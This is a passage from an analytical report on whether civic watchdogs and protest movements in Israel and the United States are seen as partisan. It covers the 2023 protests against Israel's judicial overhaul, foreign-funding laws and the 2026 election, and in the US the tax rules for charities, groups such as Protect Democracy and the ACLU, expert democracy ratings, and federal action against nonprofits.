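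Critics on the left had the opposite complaint. Arab activists asked why they should join the Jewish center-left's struggle when few Jews came to their protests about crime in Arab towns. One recalled that about 25,000 people had demonstrated against the 2018 law defining Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, far fewer than marched against the judicial overhaul in 2023. Some also objected that talk of saving democracy left out Palestinians living under military rule.

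One academic critique uses this complaint to explain why most of the protesters did not march again when the state restricted the rights of Arab citizens and Palestinians after the war in Gaza began. It accepts that "depoliticization," meaning the focus on procedural values such as the separation of powers, brought together a coalition large enough to delay and weaken the overhaul. But it argues that because the protesters never had to agree on whom those values protected, they did not develop a lasting commitment to equality or human rights.

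Soon after the war began, police refused permits for antiwar demonstrations in the Arab cities of Umm al-Fahm and Sakhnin, saying they had too few officers, and the Supreme Court accepted this reason. The court also dismissed petitions for information about Gazans whom the state had detained and who had been in Israel legally when the war began. If the protesters had objected to these decisions, they would have been criticizing the court they had just spent nine months defending.

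Polls by an institute at Reichman University are consistent with the critique. Between July and November 2023, the share of respondents who would guarantee free speech to people who speak "against the state" fell from 67 to 54 percent. Among Jews, support for doing more to promote equality for Arab citizens fell from 56 to 41 percent. Support for banning civil society organizations that harshly criticize the state rose from 37 to 47 percent.

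These figures do not show that the narrow message was to blame. The Hamas attack of 7 October killed about 1,200 people, and attitudes of this kind usually harden in wartime. The polls also combine people who protested with people who did not. If protesters' attitudes hardened less than those of similar people who stayed home, the protests may have had some lasting benefit. The July figure is harder for the organizers to discount because it predates the attack. After six months of the largest civic protests in the country's history, more than a third of Jewish Israelis wanted to ban organizations that harshly criticized the state.

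Critics argue that the movement avoided too many substantive questions. The founders described regrets at Stanford that had little to do with the occupation. They wondered whether the movement had stayed too far from party politics. Kucik worried that it might have lost momentum by deciding not to seek the government's fall, and Zilber thought that protests had to turn civic energy into political power, because voters choose parties. Kucik also said that no one person could have run 200 groups with their own methods and politics, so the founders saw themselves as enablers, not leaders. That is a fair reply to critics who expected the Headquarters to make the groups take a common position on the Palestinians.

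An openly antigovernment campaign might have kept more people in the streets, but it would have confirmed the suspicions of Netanyahu's voters. The organizers were probably right to avoid it in 2023, when they needed a few nervous coalition members to change course. Kucik recalled that attempts to fire the defense minister, Yoav Gallant, drew about a million people into the streets within minutes and pushed some of the coalition close to defecting. Gallant, a member of Netanyahu's own party, had called in March 2023 for a pause in the legislation because the dispute over it was harming the army. Netanyahu fired him and paused the legislation the next day. Stanford's summary connects this firing to a dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men, but that dispute was tied to Gallant's second dismissal, in 2024.

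### When reservists threatened to stop serving

Gallant worried mainly about reservists. In March 2023 most of the pilots in one air force squadron said they would skip a day of training. In July more than 1,100 air force reservists, including over 400 pilots, said they would stop volunteering if the Knesset limited the court's power to review ministers' decisions. The Knesset passed that limit a few days later.

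Much of the reservists' duty was voluntary, so those who stopped serving were not necessarily disobeying an order. They argued that they had agreed to risk their lives for a democracy, and that Israel would no longer be one under the overhaul. Some also feared prosecution abroad, because foreign courts have more reason to pursue Israeli soldiers if Israel's own courts are not independent.

The threat to stop serving was a personal sacrifice for those who made it, many of whom had built their lives around the service. It was good evidence that they were sincere, but not that they were nonpartisan. Government supporters saw a pilot's warning that the plan was dangerous as expert opinion, but they saw a refusal to fly as using the country's defense to overrule the Knesset. Netanyahu and his ministers called it "refusal to serve," a serious accusation in a country where most Jewish families have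 someone in uniform. The protesters' military service had protected them from the charge of disloyalty, and threatening to withhold it made that charge more persuasive.

The government had a reasonable argument that if pilots can stop flying to protest a law on the courts, soldiers on the right can refuse to evacuate settlements, as some did when Israel left Gaza in 2005. Anyone who condemned the soldiers in 2005 and praised the pilots in 2023 would need a rule that distinguishes the two cases. One possible distinction is that the soldiers disobeyed orders while the pilots withdrew from voluntary duty. That distinction is real, but it would also allow right-wing volunteers to withdraw from the air force over a peace agreement.

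Veterans might have kept more of their standing on the right if they had spoken at demonstrations out of uniform and had not threatened to refuse reserve duty, although the government would then have had less reason to listen. The threat influenced Defense Minister Yoav Gallant and, through him, the pause in the legislation in March.

### After 7 October

When Hamas attacked, the reservists reported for duty, including those who had said they would stop serving. Brothers in Arms called on its members to serve and turned its protest network into a relief operation for survivors and evacuated families. Other protest groups did the same. This was strong evidence against the claim that the protesters had abandoned the country.

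Although reservists returned to duty on the day of the attack, their opponents could still say that their earlier threats to stop serving had invited it, because Hamas might already have concluded over the summer that Israel was divided. Hamas may have chosen its moment partly for that reason, but it had been preparing for much longer, and the government had also contributed to the division by pressing on with the overhaul.

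Relief work may have improved the groups' reputation without making their criticism more acceptable. In the Civic Polls, Hungarians valued civil organizations much more consistently for helping people than for confronting the government. In Israel, support for banning harsh critics of the state rose while protest groups were packing food for evacuees, though respondents may have been thinking of human rights organizations that criticized the war.

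The war halted the legislation, as a centrist party joined an emergency government on condition that the Knesset pass only laws connected with the war. Levin still delayed appointments by refusing for months to convene the committee that selects judges. The overhaul resumed in March 2025, when the Knesset passed a law replacing the bar association's two lawyers on the committee with one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. Under that law, a Supreme Court appointment needs a vote from each political side but none from the judges. The law was milder than the 2023 plan, which would have let the coalition choose judges alone.

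The protesters, meanwhile, turned to demanding early elections and the return of the hostages. The call for elections meant they could no longer claim to oppose a policy but not the government. Petruschka said in May 2026 that the movement had since "folded into" the coming election campaign, in the words of Stanford's summary. That was a sensible way to pursue its aims, but a group that joins an election campaign cannot later ask the losing side to treat it as nonpartisan.

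### The Movement's petitions under different governments

The Movement for Quality Government has the longest record to examine. Shraga founded it in March 1990, after Labor leader Shimon Peres tried to form a government by winning over ultra-Orthodox parties that had been in coalition with Likud. Shraga told JNS that both left and right had given Israel "a bunch of crooks."

| Year | In government | What the Movement asked the court to do | Who stood to lose |
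|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Labor | Make Yitzhak Rabin dismiss Aryeh Deri, a minister facing corruption charges | Labor's coalition with Shas, Deri's ultra-Orthodox party |
| 2015 | Likud | Disqualify Deri and Yoav Gallant as ministers | Likud's coalition |
| 2020 | Likud, later with the centrist Blue and White | Stop Netanyahu from forming a government while under indictment; strike down parts of the power-sharing deal | Likud and Blue and White |
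| 2022 | A broad coalition opposed to Netanyahu | Block a reserved place for Idit Silman on Likud's list of candidates | Likud |
| 2023 | Likud | Remove Deri after a conviction for tax offenses | Likud's coalition |
| 2025 | Likud | Order a criminal investigation of Netanyahu and his choice to head the security service | Likud |

The 1993 case is the best evidence of fairness. The court ruled against Rabin days before he signed the Oslo Accords with the Palestinians, and Shas then left the government, which cost Rabin his majority. A group working for the left would have had good reason to wait. But the case is more than 30 years old, and a Shas voter could read the record as a long pursuit of Deri, whom the Movement challenged under both Labor and Likud. Bob's *NGO doubles-down on asking High Court to disqualify Shas leader* covers the 2015 round, which included Gallant, whose dismissal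 in 2023 brought the Movement's supporters into the streets.

The petitions of 2020 are harder to classify. The Times of Israel's *Watchdog files petition to stop Netanyahu from forming coalition while indicted* quotes the Movement's argument that a prime minister cannot sit in the dock in the morning and chair the security cabinet in the evening. The court let Netanyahu form a government. The challenge to the power-sharing deal also threatened Blue and White, because the deal promised its leader, Benny Gantz, a turn as prime minister. But Israel Hayom's *High Court challenges govt to justify Likud, Blue and White power-sharing deal* (2020) lists the left-wing party Meretz among the petitioners, and the Movement could have made its legal case without appearing alongside a party. Levin, then speaker of the Knesset, called the court's request for an explanation politically motivated.

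Under the coalition that replaced Netanyahu in 2021, the Movement had a chance to show that it would challenge his opponents. But in the Silman case, it challenged his own party, Likud, which was then in opposition. Silman had helped bring down the coalition by leaving it, and Israel National News reports that the Movement went to court over the place Likud had apparently guaranteed her. The Movement's objection may still have been correct, since parties should not buy defections.

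Most of the other petitions targeted Netanyahu's governments, but this is weak evidence of partisanship because he has been prime minister for most of the time since 2009. Some also protected interests that cross party lines. In July 2026 the Movement for Quality Government (2026) challenged a law that lengthened mandatory military service from 30 to 32 months, two days after the Knesset had, in the words of the group's lawyer, granted "immunity to draft dodgers." Many right-wing families with sons in combat units have the same complaint. The 2025 petition, announced in the Movement for Quality Government's *We petitioned the High Court of Justice*, was less likely to appeal to them. It accused Netanyahu and David Zini, a retired general, of obstruction of justice and leaking secrets, among other offenses.

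Kohelet has its own consistency problem. It objects that anyone in Israel can take a political question to court, yet it petitioned against a gas agreement with Lebanon that Prime Minister Yair Lapid, a rival of Netanyahu, concluded shortly before the 2022 election. Using a rule while campaigning to change it is not hypocrisy. The court found the agreement reasonable. Bar-Yoshafat contrasts this ruling with one from 1999, when the court stopped Netanyahu from closing Palestinian offices in Jerusalem just before a vote, but two cases are too few to show that the court favored the left.

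### Laws on foreign-government money

Israel's funding laws treat money from foreign governments differently from money from private donors abroad. A 2011 law required nonprofits to report every three months on donations from foreign governments and bodies those governments fund, including each donation's purpose and conditions. Adalah, a legal center for Arab citizens' rights, argues in *Foreign Government Funding Law* that this was unnecessary because nonprofits already had to list their donors. It also objects that the law exempted the Jewish Agency and several other Zionist institutions.

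Under rules the Knesset added in 2016, groups that get most of their money from foreign governments must say so in advertisements, reports and letters to officials, on their websites, and at Knesset committee meetings. Library of Congress' *Israel* (2016) gives the fine for a violation as 29,200 shekels, then about $7,600. Netanyahu said the public had a right to know when foreign countries were interfering in Israeli affairs.

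According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel law targets human rights groups* (2016), the justice ministry expected the law to cover 25 groups, most of them human rights, Arab-run or left-wing organizations. Many organizations that support Israeli settlements depend on private foreign donors, so the law did not apply to them. It also would not have covered Kohelet or the Protest Headquarters, the main groups on opposite sides in 2023. Kohelet relied mostly on private American donations, and the Protest Headquarters got about a third of its money from Jews abroad.

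A rule meant to tell Israelis who is trying to influence them from abroad should cover foreign billionaires, though there is a case for treating governments differently because a foreign state has its own interests and more money than most private donors. Either way, the label probably has only a modest effect on opinion, judging by Efrat and Yair's experiment.

Later proposals aimed to cut off the groups' funding from foreign governments. A bill to tax these donations at 65 percent stalled in May 2023. Avitan Cohen and Ettinger (2023) report in *Israel hits pause on NGO bill amid international pressure* that the Biden administration and European foreign ministries had complained about it. The pressure protected the groups' funding for a while, but it also gave the bill's supporters another example of foreign governments telling Israel what to do.

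A new bill with an 80 percent tax passed a preliminary vote in February 2025. It would also have stopped courts from hearing cases brought by groups that got most of their money from foreign states and none from Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported. By July the Knesset's constitution committee was discussing a different version. That version would require groups with foreign-government money to promise not to criticize the government or lobby the Knesset for three years, according to *Attempts to restrict the funding sources of civil society organizations*, an alert from EU SEE, a network that monitors civic freedoms. A group that refused would pay a 23 percent tax on the donations, and one that broke the promise would pay 46 percent.

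Simcha Rothman, the committee's chair, argued that people with unpopular views should not get a megaphone paid for by foreign governments, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is a legitimate worry, but the bill did not address it consistently. A group could have taken a German grant tax-free as long as it kept quiet about the government, so the bill would have taxed criticism. The same newspaper reports that any group with foreign funding would have paid higher fees to petition the High Court. These fees might have applied to the Movement for Quality Government, which told JNS that it received about $15,000 a year, or half a percent of its budget, from an American government cultural center.

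Opposition parties were not quick to defend the groups. Mistaclim's *Only 19 Members of the Knesset From the Opposition Voted Against*, a page from a left-wing campaign site, criticizes the turnout in the preliminary vote. Some members may simply have been absent, but the low turnout does not fit well with the claim that the groups work for the opposition parties. The committee ended its July 2025 debate without a vote, shortly before a long recess and during a coalition crisis.

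### After the 2026 election

The election of October 2026 left both Netanyahu's bloc and the main opposition without a majority, according to ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026). Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, then won the backing of 67 Knesset members to try to form a government. Karni (2026), in *‘We will not be intimidated’*, reports that 46 members still backed Netanyahu and that Eisenkot's allies planned to replace the speaker and repeal laws they considered dangerous to democracy. On 1 December their alliance had 48 seats and needed 13 more votes, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026). Eisenkot told the president on 6 December that he had formed a government, and Lubell and Scheer (2026), in *Israel's Eisenkot announces new government, set to unseat Netanyahu*, expected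 a confidence vote within days. Netanyahu remains prime minister until the Knesset approves the new government.

The people who led the protests now have allies close to power. In July, as members of the left-wing Democrats chose their candidates, Barnea (2026) warned them in *The Democrats walk a tightrope between protest and power* against turning a future coalition into a permanent street protest. Watchdogs, by contrast, may find it hard to protest against a coalition they like.

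Repealing the overhaul will be an early test for these groups. If the new majority repeals the 2025 law on selecting judges, the opposition, which would now include Likud, will lose the veto the law gives it. Groups that opposed the law because it weakened the judges' role can consistently support repeal, but they would be more convincing if they also asked for some protection for the opposition. Kohelet would have to accept repeal as the final decision of an elected Knesset.

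Yair Golan, leader of the Democrats, has promised to bar indicted candidates from running for prime minister (Azulay, 2026, *'Our soldiers' blood is on your hands'*). The Movement for Quality Government asked the court for something similar in 2020, so supporting such a law would fit its record. But the law would also keep Netanyahu, who leads the rival party, out of the next election. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee faced a comparable choice over term limits and opposed a rule that would have kept out experienced Fidesz politicians. The Movement could ask that the law apply only to indictments filed after it passes, which would preserve the principle without barring Netanyahu.

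Military service may produce the hardest case. In November, *'History will not forgive them'* (Azulay and Karni, 2026) described Eisenkot's plan for a minority government with outside support from Arab and ultra-Orthodox parties. The ultra-Orthodox parties want to keep religious students out of the army, and the Movement has fought such exemptions in court for more than 20 years. If Eisenkot trades exemptions for votes, the Movement will have to decide whether to sue a government that many of its members wanted.

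## United States groups between legal neutrality and party division

Most watchdogs in the United States are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so they pay no income tax and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. Even if a watchdog follows this rule for decades, many Republicans may still see it as part of the Democratic Party.

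### What the tax rules cover

Lawyers call the ban the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, who proposed it as a senator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban violates freedom of speech. In 1983 it upheld a related limit on lobbying, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidize charities' lobbying, not silenced them.

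The ban leaves charities plenty of room. They can register voters, host debates, do a limited amount of lobbying and take positions on issues that divide the candidates. They can also criticize officials and sue them. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, has explained the boundary with 21 invented cases. The IRS (2007) examples include these:

| What the charity or its leader does | Campaigning? | Why |
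|---|---|---|
| Registers voters at a state fair | No | Nobody mentions a candidate or party |
| Phones voters about the environment and offers rides to the polls only to those who agree with the challenger | Yes | The help favors one candidate |
| A hospital's chief executive endorses a candidate in an ad paid for by the campaign | No | The executive speaks personally and uses no hospital money |
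| A university president endorses a candidate in the alumni newsletter and pays for the space | Yes | The newsletter is an official publication |
| A university runs ads before a primary asking people to call a senator about a bill | No | The ads concern a coming vote in the Senate and do not mention the election |

Criticizing an official who is running again becomes riskier for a charity as the election approaches. The IRS considers whether the statement mentions voting, whether the issue divides the candidates, and whether the charity was already speaking about that issue regularly. A watchdog that has criticized a president's treatment of the courts every few months is therefore safer than one that starts in October of an election year.

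The IRS rarely investigates charities for alleged campaigning. It investigated 205 from fiscal year 2010 through 2017, or about 26 a year out of more than a million. Charities that violate the ban on campaigning can face a special tax or, in extreme cases, lose their tax exemption, according to the IRS. Because investigations are so rare, a group's continued exemption is weak evidence that it has followed the ban.

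The Trump administration also wants to read the rule more narrowly for churches. Two churches and two religious nonprofits challenged the rule in 2024. The Biden administration defended it, but the Trump administration joined the plaintiffs in asking a court to stop the IRS from enforcing it against the two churches. The administration argued that what a minister tells a congregation during services is religious communication and so does not break the rule. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. In September the Justice Department told an appeals court that it largely agreed with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026). If ministers may endorse candidates from the pulpit, legal neutrality will require less of churches than of secular charities, which may not endorse anyone.

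Even if nobody disputed that a group had complied with the law, voters could not tell from that whether it treats the parties alike. In 2023 the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) helped six Colorado voters, all Republicans or independents, sue to keep Trump off the state's primary ballot. The suit relied on a clause of the Constitution that bars officials who have engaged in insurrection from returning to office. CREW endorsed nobody and was asking a court to apply an eligibility rule, but Trump's supporters saw a charity trying to stop them from voting for their candidate. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled for the voters, but in March 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision, holding that states cannot enforce the clause against candidates for federal office. Because the three liberal justices agreed with that result, it was easier for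 Republicans to see the lawsuit as an abuse of the courts.

### Protect Democracy and its conservative recruits

Protect Democracy has tried to bring people from both political sides into one organization. Three former lawyers from Barack Obama's White House, including Ian Bassin and Justin Florence, founded it in early 2017, soon after Trump first took office. It calls itself nonpartisan and has hired conservatives, including Amanda Carpenter, a former communications director for the Republican senator Ted Cruz.

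Conservative staff can spot language that would put Republicans off and challenge assumptions their colleagues share. They are less useful for convincing Trump's supporters that a group is nonpartisan. Carpenter had published a book criticizing Trump before joining, and a group working for the Democrats would also want to hire a Republican who had broken with the party's leader. A recruit who had supported Trump's policies and objected only to a particular breach of the law would be more convincing.

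The group's work on legislation is better evidence of nonpartisanship. While Joe Biden was president, it supported bills to limit the powers of any president. It also backed the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, which passed with votes from both parties and confirmed that the vice president has only a ceremonial role in counting electoral votes. Some Republicans may see the law as a rebuke to Trump, because his attempt to overturn the 2020 election prompted it. But the first vice president it bound was a Democrat, Kamala Harris, who in January 2025 counted the electoral votes that made Trump president again.

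Critics place Protect Democracy firmly on the left. In a New York Post report, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*, Franey (2026) calls it a "left-leaning legal powerhouse" and notes that it sued the Treasury and the IRS in 2026 for allegedly using the tax code against the administration's opponents. For the reasons given earlier, a lawsuit against the government is weak evidence of partisanship.

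The group's own language can make the charge easier to believe. In a column for Nonprofit Quarterly in the spring of 2026, its staff accused the administration of using talk of foreign influence "to go after domestic political opponents." They meant to describe the government's motive, but a skeptical reader could take the phrase as an admission that the nonprofits under investigation are political opponents. They could have made the same accusation without that problem by writing "critics" instead. They also conceded that governments can have good reasons to investigate foreign influence and that openness about funding can serve the public, points a Republican reader might accept.

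### The Society for the Rule of Law

The Society for the Rule of Law seeks credibility through its members' political backgrounds. It began in 2018 as Checks & Balances, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers that included George Conway. In 2023 Conway relaunched it under its present name with J. Michael Luttig, a former federal judge appointed by President George H. W. Bush, and Barbara Comstock, a former Republican member of Congress. They argued that the Federalist Society, the main network of conservative lawyers, had failed to speak out against Trump's attacks on the constitutional order.

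When Luttig calls an action by Trump unlawful, critics cannot plausibly say that he dislikes conservative judges or limited government. His open conservatism is close to the disclosure that Shapiro recommended for journalists. His natural audience is the third of Republicans who told SNF Agora Institute pollsters that a president must obey court decisions.

The founders' later choices made this harder. Luttig endorsed Harris for president in 2024. Conway had already helped found the Lincoln Project, which ran ads against Trump, and in January 2026 he entered a Democratic primary for Congress. Tax law does not attribute a leader's personal endorsement to the organization, as the hospital executive example shows, but voters may. A Republican who learns that Luttig backed Harris may begin to treat his legal opinions as a Democrat's.

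Luttig and Conway could reply that they saw Trump as a danger to the Constitution and that staying silent in an election would have been irresponsible. Zhang's experiment with *Nature* suggests that they lost trust among the people they were best placed to persuade. The society could limit the damage by having members who have endorsed nobody make its public statements, although conservative lawyers willing to criticize Trump without supporting his opponent may be hard to find.

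### The ACLU's ads and its work for the NRA

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920, built its reputation by defending the rights of people most of its supporters disliked. In the late 1970s it defended neo-Nazis who wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, a town with many Holocaust survivors, and lost tens of thousands of members. The ACLU weakened that reputation in 2018 but acted consistently with it in 2024.

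In the fall of 2018 the ACLU opposed Trump's nomination of Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court after Christine Blasey Ford accused him of sexual assault, which he denied. It had a policy of not supporting or opposing judicial candidates, but its national board voted to make an exception. The ACLU then spent more than $1 million on an ad that placed Kavanaugh's denial beside denials by Bill Cosby, Harvey Weinstein and Bill Clinton. It also spent roughly $800,000 on an ad in Georgia that closely resembled a campaign ad for Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor.

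Both were legal. The ACLU has a charity, which handles much of its litigation, and a separate organization, which can do some political work but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. The ban on campaigning by charities covers only elected offices, so it does not apply to Supreme Court nominations, which the Senate votes on.

Ira Glasser, who led the ACLU from 1978 to 2001, has accused his successors of turning a neutral civil liberties group into a progressive one. Other civil libertarians objected that the Kavanaugh ad treated a man's denial as a sign of guilt, although the ACLU had spent a century insisting on fair procedures for the accused. The ACLU could answer that a confirmation hearing is not a criminal trial and that nobody has a right to sit on the Supreme Court. It had also opposed three earlier nominees, William Rehnquist, Robert Bork and Samuel Alito, but Republican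 presidents had nominated all of them.

The second episode began earlier that year, when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA said she had also privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it cut ties with the group. The ACLU disagreed with the NRA about guns but represented it at the Supreme Court, arguing that officials must not use their power over companies to punish a group for its views.

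In December 2023, less than a year before a presidential election, the ACLU announced that it would represent the NRA, an ally of the Republican Party, in its lawsuit against Maria Vullo, a former official in New York's Democratic state government. The ACLU's New York affiliate declined to join. A group working for the Democrats would have had good reason to turn down the case, since the NRA had many other lawyers. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An appeals court decided the next year that Vullo was nevertheless immune from the lawsuit, so the NRA lost its claim for damages, although the Supreme Court's ruling remains a precedent.

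This was a better signal of fairness than most of the ACLU's lawsuits against Democratic presidents. The ACLU challenged Obama over surveillance and Biden over limits on asylum, which shows that it does not take orders from the party. But in the asylum case it wanted Biden to be more generous to migrants, so a Republican could conclude that the ACLU is to the left of the Democrats and not think it any fairer.

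There is little evidence of how either episode affected the ACLU's reputation, and there appears to be no published poll of the same people's views of the group before and after either one. Its membership grew from about 400,000 to more than 1.8 million after the 2016 election, but most of that growth came before the 2018 ads. People who joined to fight Trump probably made such ads more tempting and a client like the NRA harder to explain.

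The ads probably reached more people than the lawsuit did. Television viewers saw them whether or not they followed the courts, while news about a First Amendment case mostly reaches people who do. Even if the lawsuit gave lawyers a good reason to think the ACLU was fair, the ads may have given many more voters a reason to think it was partisan.

### Do expert ratings lean left?

Watchdogs often support their warnings with expert ratings of democracy, which look more neutral than their own opinions. Bright Line Watch, a project run by political scientists, has surveyed political science faculty at American universities since 2017. It invites about 10,000 people, and usually 500 to 1,000 respond. Respondents rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and judge how well the country meets 30 principles, such as equal voting rights and respect for judicial independence.

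Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, argues that such projects call themselves nonpartisan while relying on left-leaning scholars. It adds that scholars who warn of democratic decline get more media invitations. According to the site, Bright Line Watch's score was between 60 and 70 from Trump's first term to the end of Biden's. The score fell to about 53 early in Trump's second term and recovered to 60 around the end of 2025. It dropped to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and was 57 in the next survey.

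The recovery to 60 counts against the idea that the experts mark Trump down in every survey. The drop after Maduro's capture is harder to interpret, because experts may have worried that a president had used force without Congress, which is a question about democracy, or they may have disliked the policy.

Some members of the project have examined the charge of bias themselves. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) responds to the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who had found that expert ratings of democracy around the world were falling while more objective measures were not. Little and Meng suspected that heavy news coverage of threats to democracy had made experts more pessimistic. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledged that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it."

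They first checked whether the most worried experts were answering most often. Experts who took part in many surveys gave about the same ratings as those who took part in one or two. They then used an October 2022 survey to compare experts by their use of Twitter (now X). Those who posted about American democracy at least weekly rated it 66 on average, users who rarely posted about it rated it 68, and non-users rated it 65. Frequent posters were somewhat more pessimistic than other users about the next five and ten years, but not significantly more pessimistic than non-users.

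The third test concerned V-Dem, whose scores depend on a small number of experts for each country. Of 544 political scientists, V-Dem had invited 60 to rate countries. Those 60 were more optimistic than the others about 12 of 13 countries, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The project's experts also consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the general public.

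These results count against the claim that alarmists have taken over the panels. They do not answer Liberty Nation's main complaint, because the expert comparisons were all between groups of political scientists. If nearly the whole profession leans left, both frequent and occasional participants will lean left.

On partisanship, the findings support the critics. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared experts with ordinary party supporters on which of the 30 principles they thought the country was meeting. The correlation between experts' and Democrats' answers was about 0.80 throughout, where 1 would mean that the answers rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between experts and Republicans was moderate at first, fell sharply in late 2019 and again after the 2020 election, and partly recovered in late 2022.

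Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues give two possible explanations for why the experts' judgments resembled those of Democrats. The experts probably lean Democratic, as American professors do, or Democrats may have judged the facts more accurately. The second explanation is convincing on election fraud, because courts had rejected Trump's claims and recounts had contradicted them. It is less clear why experts became less worried about politically motivated investigations after 2020. The government may have behaved better under Biden, or the experts may have trusted a president they preferred.

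A 2024 survey of experts raises the same difficulty. Campus Times, a student newspaper at the University of Rochester, reports that 87 percent of the experts saw the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential immunity as a threat to democracy. When asked about the Democrats' nomination of Harris without a primary, 61 percent saw no effect and 31 percent saw a benefit, so at most 8 percent saw harm. Both answers are defensible, because immunity affects every future president and parties may choose candidates as they like, but a Republican would still notice that both favored the Democrats.

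Bright Line Watch does not ask its experts which party they support, so it cannot test for bias in the most obvious way, by comparing Republican and Democratic experts. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues explain that they want respondents to know the project values them for their expertise, which may help keep busy professors in the survey. Until someone makes that comparison, a watchdog speaking to Republicans would do better to cite a specific court order the government ignored, which they can look up, than a score of 57 from a panel they have some reason to doubt.

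### Federal action against nonprofits

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025). In it, he cites Kirk's murder, the killing of a health insurance executive, two attempts on his own life, an attempt on Justice Kavanaugh's, and a rise of more than 1,000 percent in attacks on immigration officers. He argues that such violence comes from organized campaigns, so investigators must find the people who plan and fund it.

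The memorandum directs FBI-led task forces to investigate organizations, staff and donors that aid political violence. They must also investigate nonprofits with close foreign ties that break the law on foreign agents or launder money to support domestic terrorism. The head of the IRS must make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence "directly or indirectly," and must refer offenders for possible prosecution.

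A government has a duty to investigate murders and anyone who paid for them, and a charity has no right to fund violence. But the memorandum also lists beliefs that supposedly connect the attackers, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity, and "extremism on migration, race, and gender." An official could describe the views of many peaceful organizations in those words. The memorandum's list of attacks omits the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, three months earlier. A watchdog that listed only one party's victims could not claim to be nonpartisan, and it is fair to hold a government to the same standard.

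The memorandum created no new crimes. In *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez (2026) concede that the memorandum gave the government no new powers, but argue that it helps agencies combine existing ones. In December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered investigators to trace the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and pursue tax crimes. The Justice Department also began investigating George Soros's Open Society Foundations over allegations that include material support for terrorism.

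Claims of foreign influence added to the pressure. Congressional committees questioned nonprofit leaders about foreign money, and in November 2025 the administration designated four European groups as foreign terrorist organizations over alleged ties to antifa, a loose antifascist movement. It is a crime to give such a group money, training or expert advice. Protect Democracy's staff warn in Nonprofit Quarterly that this puts American organizations with contacts abroad at risk, and they compare the language to that of the Russian and Hungarian governments.

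The administration next targeted tax exemptions. Franey reported in August 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's advisers were drafting a plan that could end the exemptions of the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros; the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist groups; and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights organization. The administration described the plan as a crackdown on "bogus" charities. At the normal corporate rate, the three would have owed about $165 million for 2024, nearly all of it from the Open Society Foundations. The SPLC would have owed only about $354,000, but without the exemption its donors could also no longer deduct their gifts.

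Removing a group's tax exemption normally takes years. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* describes a planned order that would use a provision on terrorist organizations to let the president suspend a group's exemption immediately. Officials had spent months on the order, which The Wall Street Journal first reported. A group would have to keep operating without the exemption while it tried to clear its name.

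In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators objected that the administration reportedly wanted much of the tax crackdown finished before the November midterm elections. They pointed out that federal law bars senior officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and that violators face up to five years in prison. They also recalled that in 2013, after the IRS had given conservative groups' applications extra scrutiny, Republicans insisted that politics must never influence tax enforcement. Conservatives who remember that episode may feel that the other side is now getting the same treatment. A later inspector general's report found that the IRS had also singled out some left-leaning groups, but the Republicans' principle was right regardless of which groups it protected.

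By mid-November 2026, the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the crackdown. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes The New York Times, which had seen part of an internal memo. The part it saw did not name the subjects, and the Times did not know whether the investigations were still active. It is therefore unclear whether the IRS had evidence of ordinary tax crimes or was looking for a way to punish critics. Walker's *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) adds that IRS officials reviewed the payment records of people protesting outside an immigration jail in New Jersey, along with organizations that the administration believed were funding them.

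An accusation can hurt a group long before a court considers it. By July 2026, major online giving platforms had suspended donations to the SPLC. *If Federal Courts Don't Trust Trump's DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?* (Rush, Marks and Schulkin, 2026) criticized the platforms for deferring to a Justice Department that judges no longer trusted. The ACLU's victory for the NRA could help such groups, but only if they can show that officials threatened the platforms. The precedent gives a charity no claim if a platform drops it for fear of bad publicity.

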